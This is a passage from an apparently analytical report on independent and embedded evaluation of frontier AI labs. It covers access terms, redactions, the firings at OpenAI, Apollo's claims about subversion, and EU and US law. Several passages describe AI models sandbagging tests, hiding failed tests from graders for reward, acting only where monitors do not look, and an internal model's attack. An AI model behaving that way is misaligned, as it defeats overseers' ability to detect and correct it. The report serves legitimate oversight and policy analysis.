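Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI a letter on 29 October raising some of these questions. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired other staff for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and gave the company until 13 November to answer.

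METR declined to comment on the firings when NPR asked. It may have been cautious because it needed OpenAI's cooperation, or it may just have been reluctant to discuss another employer's personnel decisions when it might not know the facts. Later in October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, so it was still willing to report problems at the company.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors much more tightly. OpenAI did not end the work. In its statement on the firings, the company said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and METR was among the four groups it named in November.

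The researchers also feared that the firings would discourage their former colleagues from talking openly. "Terminations such as ours, executed and communicated so abruptly, are chilling the open culture", they wrote, in a passage Forlini quotes. The same inequality applies to an employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a problem, except that *V* is now the employee's job. The employee gets little public credit for helping, so even a small perceived risk could prevent the conversation. Uncertainty about the rules makes this worse, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

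OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers, as Riley recalls. These two disputed cases give employees a reason to want written permission before they speak to an evaluator, though they do not establish that OpenAI punishes contact with outsiders. If every answer requires permission, an evaluator with a few days or weeks will get fewer answers, and it may never learn which questions its contacts decided not to discuss.

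## Evaluators working inside the labs since September 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a developer's systems for weeks or months, usually in its offices. They can question staff, read internal documents and see how the company uses its models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September 2026. In November, METR published two reports from its work at Anthropic, and by early December Apollo Research and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much Apollo could see.

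### What embedding aims to fix

An evaluator with only API access to a model cannot see how the developer supervises it, including what permissions it has inside the company and who reads the alerts about it. GovAI therefore recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models stay aligned throughout development.

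Being inside also helps an evaluator investigate unexpected results. Suppose a new snapshot deliberately fails the tree-planting charity's arithmetic test much more often than the previous one. An evaluator outside the company can run more tests but can only guess at the cause. An embedded evaluator could look up which training tasks the developer added between the two snapshots, check whether any rewarded hiding a result, and talk to the engineer who built them.

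Deep access may also be safer on site. An evaluator that reads raw reasoning traces on the developer's computers does not need to store copies on its own systems, which matters because attackers have already targeted METR. But evaluators working on site are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work. GovAI suggests supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they can take off site. These precautions are sensible, but each gives the developer more control over how the evaluator works.

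### The pilots before September

METR ran the main early trials. The broadest was the pilot for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and no later pilot has covered as many companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared raw traces and answered a questionnaire, but did not get editorial control over the public report. METR's understanding of the companies' internal practices depended partly on whether their answers were complete.

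METR had also begun to work on site. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. GovAI calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

The second took place at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to GovAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material also forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

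The March pilot is good evidence that even a brief stay can reveal problems that a company's staff have missed. It is weaker evidence that a brief stay is enough for propensity testing. An evaluator who gets past a monitor has immediately shown that it can be evaded, but may need months of records to show that training has taught a model to deceive.

### The September promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", writing that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

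Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The pledge described there is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by letting an outside group test a model through an API for three days.

Altman's phrase is stronger but does not specify which employee he meant. An alignment researcher at OpenAI needs to see training records, but an accountant does not. GovAI is more specific, comparing evaluators with staff who conduct similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asks for "access equivalent to that of their own highly privileged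 employees". This includes the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces, along with candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The companies had not settled these details when they made their promises. On the day of the letter, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

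OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document's four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether its teams had followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

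At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources. Apollo added that findings also have to influence the company's decisions. A developer could give evaluators every record they ask for and still ignore their conclusions.

### METR at Anthropic

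On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. This arrangement is close to GovAI's definition of employee-like access.

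*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

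Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of the categories, which is the weak point. METR can object publicly, but readers cannot judge who is right without seeing the material.

Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also rules out those with other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture, which helps companies and governments deploy AI, could have trouble meeting that condition if it does much other business with Anthropic.

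### The four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on 16 November. Three of them (Apollo, METR and Transluce) will assess its models or its safety work and report publicly. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. A dash means the term is unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's commitment | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December |
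| Models | — | Selected public and unreleased models and snapshots | Snapshots from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| Reasoning traces | — | Not on OpenAI's list for the first stage | Samples of training and test runs | Raw traces |
| Who sets the scope | — | Four agreed claims; the two sides dispute how much access follows | METR sets priorities within an agreed run and agreed access | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on further requests |
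| Payment | None; METR refuses it | — | None; METR refuses it | None; OpenAI pays for computing |
| Staff approval | — | — | — | OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | Preset categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, including evidence | — | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | METR may criticise redactions publicly | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

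Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo plans one report on the behavior that training rewards and another on the remaining questions. It says the arrangement has "scoped rules of access". The title of its announcement calls the work a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, which suggests that Apollo did not regard it as a full embedded evaluation.

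METR's first assessment is narrower and may be easier to finish. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one very large training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities and run its own experiments within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

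This fits METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which proposes separate assessments of alignment, of whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR wants the alignment assessment to examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, which requires snapshots and records from the training run more than a long list of models.

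Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests rather than its models, to learn how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It will read selected internal evaluations, documents from safety cases and many transcripts, and can run some of its own tests. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies how models work internally. It will use its own software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check in the same way as the other three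 assessors' work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. Apollo may speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

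The advantage of an approved list is that it gives some of OpenAI's staff written permission to talk to evaluators, which they had reason to want after the October firings. But it also lets OpenAI choose which employees evaluators talk to. An engineer who thinks a safety problem is being ignored may not be on the list, and would have to come forward with the company's knowledge.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. By Transluce's own description, at least one of the four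 agreements does not meet the pledge, though the four may well satisfy the accord.

### How the publication terms work

Suppose Apollo samples 1,000 attempts at coding tasks from OpenAI's training records. In 30 of them, the agent hid a failed test from its grader and received full marks. An engineer also tells Apollo that the team knew about the faulty grader and kept it running for a month to meet a deadline. Apollo wants to report that training sometimes rewarded concealment and that OpenAI knew.

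Apollo first shows OpenAI its draft. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, which Apollo says includes "evidence behind our conclusions". That could cover how the grader worked, and perhaps the figure of 30 in 1,000. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, so the conclusion that training rewarded concealment should stay in. This is a clear improvement on the terms in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which let it refuse permission for any reason.

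The word "simply" leaves room for argument, however, because an embarrassing finding about a model's propensities often also reveals a trade secret. OpenAI could say that the finding reveals how it trains its models, and that it would object to publishing this even if the result were flattering.

The engineer's remark falls under a separate rule. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, which is an official confirmation. Apollo would look for records showing when the team learned of the fault. If it found none, it would ask OpenAI to attest that the team had known. If OpenAI agreed, readers would have stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

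Attestation protects a company against one employee's careless or mistaken remark, and it helps keep the evaluator from publishing gossip. But the best tips are often facts that nobody wrote down, and OpenAI can keep those out of a report by declining to confirm them.

Apollo calls its right to explain all this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot. How much it tells readers depends on how often the developer refuses. Imagine that one in ten of the statements Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm is damaging, and that OpenAI refuses 60 per cent of the damaging requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A reader who learns of a refusal should then think there is a 40 per cent chance that it concerned something damaging:

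(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

If OpenAI refused 60 per cent of all requests, the chance would stay at 10 per cent, and evaluators would learn nothing from a refusal. A developer can therefore hide a few bad answers by also refusing many ordinary requests. Evaluators can partly counter this by publishing how many requests they made and how many the developer refused.

An evaluator can appeal when it disagrees with the developer about a redaction or access. Under Transluce's agreement, a complaint goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the earlier steps fail, Transluce can go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is not an outside arbiter because it belongs to the OpenAI organisation.

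Transluce agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An appeal is unlikely to remove this restriction, since it is part of the agreement. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one of these internal models. If Transluce found that a similar model deceived its users, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

### A conclusion without its evidence

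METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a product of its work at the company, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It is not a propensity evaluation, but it shows how the new terms work in practice. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions aimed to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

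METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

This uncertainty makes the redactions matter more. Readers would lose little by taking METR's word for it if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but experts could reasonably disagree here, so outsiders would learn a lot from seeing the data. With the data redacted, they can only decide how far to trust METR.

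Two readers might both give a worrying claim a 30 per cent chance of being true. If one thinks an evaluator would endorse the claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, the evaluator's endorsement raises that reader's estimate to 63 per cent. If the other is more sceptical and puts those figures at 60 and 40 per cent, the endorsement raises the estimate to only 39 per cent. Unless they can see the evidence, they can't argue about what it shows, only about the evaluator, so any doubt about the evaluator's independence also becomes a doubt about the finding.

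Anthropic's redaction rights over this report also look broader than the ones it announced. Anthropic described narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in METR's post. The assessment may have run under a different agreement, or the categories may cover more than Anthropic's examples suggest. Either way, readers who saw only the announcement would have overestimated how much evidence METR could publish.

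Anthropic did let evaluators publish unwelcome conclusions. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had been using redactions to suppress criticism, it would have had an obvious reason to remove that sentence.

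### What Apollo needs to see

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is based on the four claims about subversion that Apollo thinks every developer must be able to make. Testing them requires very different kinds of access. The second column of this table gives this report's assessment of what an evaluator would have to see to test each claim, and the third gives the closest items in OpenAI's list for the first stage of the pilot.

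| Claim | What an evaluator would need | What OpenAI listed |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Tasks, graders and sample attempts from every stage of training, with a record of changes to it | Selected snapshots, relevant training data, records of training interventions |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The models, their raw traces and freedom to design new tests | Selected models, test results, tools and computing |
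| Models never attempted it in internal use | Logs of internal use, including activity that monitors did not flag | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Reasoning about it would be detectable | Raw traces, the history of any training on them, and permission to test the monitors | Monitoring systems, researchers who can provide context |

The first claim shows why scope matters more than the amount of data. If Apollo drew 3,000 training tasks at random from a model's entire training and found none that rewarded subversion, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of all tasks did. If OpenAI let it sample from only one stage, the same result would support that conclusion only for that stage, and sampling another 30,000 tasks from it would not extend the conclusion to the others.

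The third claim is the hardest to establish because it contains the word "never". Suppose OpenAI's monitors cover 90 per cent of internal use and catch 80 per cent of the attempts they see. They would miss a single attempt 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) and all of three independent attempts only about 2 per cent of the time. But attempts by a model that deliberately evades oversight would not be independent. The model might act only in the 10 per cent of use that nobody monitors, and the monitors would then miss every attempt. Apollo couldn't detect this by reading what the monitors flagged, so it would also need to know what they don't cover.

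The claims also depend on one another. Finding no subversive reasoning in the internal logs is reassuring only if the monitors can detect it, and they may miss it if training has taught the model to hide it.

The fourth claim's wording became weaker between October and November. In its October post, Apollo Research wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected". For the pilot, it will assess whether such reasoning would be "detectable", which could be true even if OpenAI's monitors were switched off. The change may not matter much in practice, since OpenAI also says Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour.

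### The December dispute

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an "attempt to influence decision making" before the two sides had finished their talks. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

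The two men may be describing different things, since Meinke wrote about the full scope of the assessment and Chen about the initial access. If OpenAI intended to begin with part of one training run and expand later, Chen has a fair complaint. However, in its November list, which also covered only the first stage, OpenAI promised several models, evaluation results and monitoring systems. Part of one model's training would be much less than that. OpenAI could point out that it promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data, but most readers would not have taken those words so narrowly.

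In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen did not say what access OpenAI had intended to give. His reply does show that the two sides were still negotiating important terms after both had announced the pilot. Both were wrong to announce it before settling those terms. OpenAI received public credit for access it had not settled, and Apollo publicly named the four claims it would examine before it knew whether it could examine them.

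Nightingale took Apollo's side in a memo that Faisal quotes, writing that the access was "less than what OpenAI promised in their announcement" and that the announcement itself fell short of Altman's pledge. It judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". That judgment is hard to dispute if Meinke's description is accurate, because access to part of one model's training could support a limited version of the first claim but would reveal almost nothing about internal use.

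METR's first assessment at OpenAI also covers a single training run, but that narrow scope is appropriate because METR is only asking what happened in that run. Apollo set out to assess four claims about a model's entire development, and a narrow sample cannot support conclusions that broad. If OpenAI won't widen Apollo's access, Apollo could still publish something useful by asking narrower questions.

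According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Signing anyway was defensible for a pilot, but it weakened Apollo's position because OpenAI already had the announcement it wanted. Going public was one of the few ways Apollo had left to pressure OpenAI.

When Axios asked her about the comments, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Faisal reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing. The text of the agreement and a list of what Apollo requested and what OpenAI refused would each help show which side is right.

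### Does embedding make evaluators more dependent?

Evaluators who work inside a company need its permission for many more things than those who test a model from outside. OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. But a developer could use a vague worry about confidentiality to exclude a persistent critic, and an evaluator that expects this might leave the critic off its proposed team. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has rejected anyone.

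When evaluators work on a company's computers, the company can usually see which files they open, so it may learn what they suspect before they have reached a conclusion. Evaluators and company staff who share an office for months also get to know one another. This helps the evaluators understand what they see, but it may make it harder for them to write that a friendly colleague's safety work is poor.

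Evaluators may also become less free to use what they already know. Suppose Apollo suspects from its own tests that a released model hides its mistakes, then confirms this in OpenAI's confidential records. Any article Apollo later wrote on the subject could start a dispute over which parts came from the records. An evaluator that had stayed outside would have weaker evidence but could publish it without asking permission.

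Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they supervise. The working conditions are similar, but Anthropic has more power over METR than a bank has over its examiners. Anthropic invited METR and could decline to invite it again, whereas bank examiners in the United States work under a federal statute and a bank can't send them away.

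The strongest argument for embedding is that it lets evaluators do more work. Apollo plans to use six people for four months, or 24 person-months, which is about 35 times the staff time of METR's March pilot. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Even a restricted version of the new arrangement would give it time to build scenarios and replace those that don't work. Evaluators will also see training records that no pre-release test has included.

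The new rights to speak publicly have also been useful. Under the older contracts, an evaluator needed permission even to reveal the contract's terms. In autumn 2026, readers could learn within weeks that Anthropic had removed most of METR's key evidence and that Apollo considered its access too narrow. Both disclosures embarrassed the host lab, but neither had ended the evaluator's work there by early December. Outsiders can now see much more of the evaluators' dependence on the labs, although the evaluators are still not independent.

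Judging by its published terms, METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably gives it the deepest access any outside evaluator has had to a frontier developer. OpenAI's agreements offer more access than its usual pre-release tests, but how much more depends on what OpenAI finally gives Apollo. Apollo had already had about six months of access to hidden reasoning traces for the 2025 study, but as a research partner rather than as an assessor of the company's practices.

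Transluce may be the first to show how an evaluator copes with the new pressures. Its six weeks at OpenAI end around mid-January 2027, and the two organisations plan to follow them with a broader assessment early that year, though they have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for deeper access while OpenAI is reading what it wrote about the first visit.

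## Standards and laws that would fix access terms

Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and METR has workspace at Anthropic, because the developers agreed. Laws and shared standards could take some of these decisions away from developers. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest, with written expectations about time, model versions and what evaluators may see.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with a safety chapter that covers only the most advanced models. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Every company that signs must assess the risk of losing control of its models, and the code lists a tendency to deceive among the relevant propensities. Tests for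 scheming therefore fall well within its scope.

A signatory must normally have independent outsiders test a new model before release, in addition to its own tests. It must also give outsiders access afterwards, on different terms:

| Term | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse tests; 20 business days suits most | No period given |
| Version | The one with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and the one with the fewest safeguards |
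| Visibility | Reasoning traces, activations, relevant training data and past results, as appropriate | Reasoning traces, if available |
| Publication | No stated right to publish | The developer can normally delay it by no more than 30 business days |
| Money | Adequate computing and engineering support; nothing on fees | Free access |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer's | The developer's, using published criteria |

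Under the code, evaluators have much stronger publication rights after a model is released. If an evaluator told a developer on 1 April 2026 that its released model had deliberately failed the charity's arithmetic test, and hidden it, in 14 of 200 runs, the 30-day rule would normally let the developer delay publication only until about the middle of May. OpenAI's supplier contract set no limit on such delays. But the rule does not cover snapshots tested before release, so Apollo could still have needed permission to publish its comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4.

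To protect the tests, the code also bars a developer from storing or analysing an evaluator's inputs and the model's outputs before release without the evaluator's express permission. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could not always offer this protection for unreleased models, so the code goes further than OpenAI's practice at the time.

The word "appropriate" leaves developers a lot of room to decide how much visibility and time evaluators get. The code gives twenty business days as an example of a suitable period, but the right length depends on the risk and on how new the method is. This wording does not stop OpenAI from arguing that Apollo needed only three days to run existing tests on Astra, though the argument would be weak because Apollo warned that limited time had made its results less informative.

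There are two exceptions to the requirement for outside testing before release. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. It must also create no materially different risk scenario and have no known differences that would foreseeably make it more dangerous. New frontier models should rarely qualify, since developers release them for their greater capabilities. But the test can miss differences in propensities, because two models with the same benchmark scores can differ in how often they deceive, and a developer that has not looked for the difference does not know about it. The code calls for a safety margin to cover such uncertainty but does not set its size.

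The second exception applies when a developer searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exception must account for the missing evidence when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The code has a bigger gap for models that a company uses only internally. Signatories must complete the full assessment before they put a model on the market, and again after certain later changes. During development they only have to run lighter tests, which do not have to meet the code's standards for outside evaluation. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was not meant for release, so the code would probably not have required an outside evaluator to test it.

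The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they have done so by following the code, and those that do not sign it must show compliance by other means. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone over evaluators' access, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret "appropriate".

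### Giving "appropriate" access a meaning

Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to fill this gap. Each level combines their categories of model access, information and time. Each also corresponds to one of the code's standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | When it might suit |
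|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Inputs, outputs, raw traces, snapshots, versions without safeguards | Mostly minimal | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (state of the art) | Also word probabilities and further training on chosen data | More detail on test methods and set-up | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (more innovative) | Also activations and training by the evaluator's own methods | Comprehensive | More than 20 | Step changes, or a release that depends on the result |

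Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. But the short windows for outside propensity tests have not met even AL1.

For propensity testing, AL1 would be a large improvement because it includes raw traces and several snapshots. The information it adds about training is less useful. An evaluator at AL1 learns which topics the training data covered but needs AL3 to see a detailed breakdown. No level includes a list of the graders that reward a model during reinforcement learning, and Apollo would need that list to judge whether training encouraged deception. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for dangerous capabilities, where such records matter less.

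The levels depend partly on what developers already do. The code treats accepted practice among developers as best practice, so the minimum could stay low if companies all withhold the same thing. Conversely, once several companies have shared raw traces, as four did with METR in early 2026, another company will find it harder to call the practice unreasonable. But the levels are one group's reading of the code and bind nobody unless the Commission adopts something like them. They also do not change the terms for publication, fees or the choice of evaluator.

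### A standard written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, has also issued a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator needs:

- enough technical access for the question, which means open-ended queries at least and ideally the model's internals
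- enough computing power and time for exploratory work
- control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results
- openness about its methods

AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should not take part in evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it.

METR had two weeks and access to reasoning traces for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was probably enough for a capability test. It was also open with readers about the evaluation's limits. But OpenAI had the right to block the report, which gave it control over presentation. On a strict reading, the evaluation therefore fails AEF-1, although nobody has shown that OpenAI changed a conclusion.

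No frontier developer appears to have publicly bound itself to AEF-1. Adan and colleagues fairly criticise the standard for assuming that an evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. It can still help readers decide how much to trust a report, and evaluators can cite it in negotiations. An evaluator that walks away because a developer refuses the conditions keeps its standards but learns nothing about the model. If all the leading evaluators together refused to work without those conditions, the developer would have more to lose, particularly if the law required it to use one of them.

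### What governments can demand

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code write that the UK AI Security Institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and developers could have refused every time. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the institute had no legal means of getting it. It also cannot require a particular snapshot, raw traces or a minimum period of access.

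The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works through voluntary agreements. In 2025 the US government refocused it on national security, including vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems. It can still test American models, but the refocusing shows that a government tester's priorities can shift when the administration changes.

The EU's AI Office has powers that neither of these bodies has. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it wants to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, appoint independent experts, and fine a company that refuses. Article 92 is the closest thing in force to a guaranteed right to test. A group like Apollo could in principle test a model on the Commission's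 behalf without needing to stay on good terms with the developer. However, the power is meant for investigations and does not entitle an evaluator to test every new model.

UK AISI points out that state-backed evaluators can draw on national security expertise, which private groups lack. Critics doubt that governments can hire enough people who understand frontier models, and the drafters of the EU code shared some of that concern. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and urged the Commission to change how it recruits. But they also noted that the UK institute had already hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying far above normal government rates and hiring fast. The EU has the legal power that Britain lacks, but it is still building its staff.

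### Bills in Congress and state laws

Three US proposals would change evaluators' position, though none was law in early December 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the furthest developed, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) says the bill's duties, including independent audits, depend on the developer's size.

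Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them alongside the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

| Measure | Status | What it would settle for evaluators |
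|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Assessment of the largest developers every six months, by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual audits of large developers from 2028, by competent and financially independent auditors |
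| California SB 813 | Law | State recognition of qualified evaluators, with no duty on developers to use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | A pilot with up to five approved evaluators |

The MONITOR Act would do the most to change developers' incentives about when to start evaluations. If a release needed approval, the developer would have a reason to start the evaluation early, because a late or inconclusive result could delay the launch. A regulator under pressure to approve models quickly might still accept weak evidence, so the benefit depends on what the regulator counts as a finished evaluation.

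A fixed schedule would be less useful for evaluating individual models. OpenAI alone released at least four between February and July 2026. An assessment every six months could examine how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, but it could not test every one of those models before release.

The SAFE AI Act would legally require part of the embedding that Anthropic and OpenAI allow voluntarily, at least for government staff. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. It appears to be the proposal that Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

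Illinois has the only state law in the table that requires outside audits of developers. The law doesn't name an authority to approve auditors, so developers will presumably choose their own. The audits concern catastrophic risk, which an auditor could interpret as requiring a review of a company's safety procedures but no new tests of whether its models deceive. The three federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a federal law would not necessarily displace the Illinois audits.

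Anthropic has circulated a narrower federal bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Few propensity findings would meet that test; Astra's rare falsification of data labels, for example, fell far short of it.

### Licensed evaluators and an arbiter

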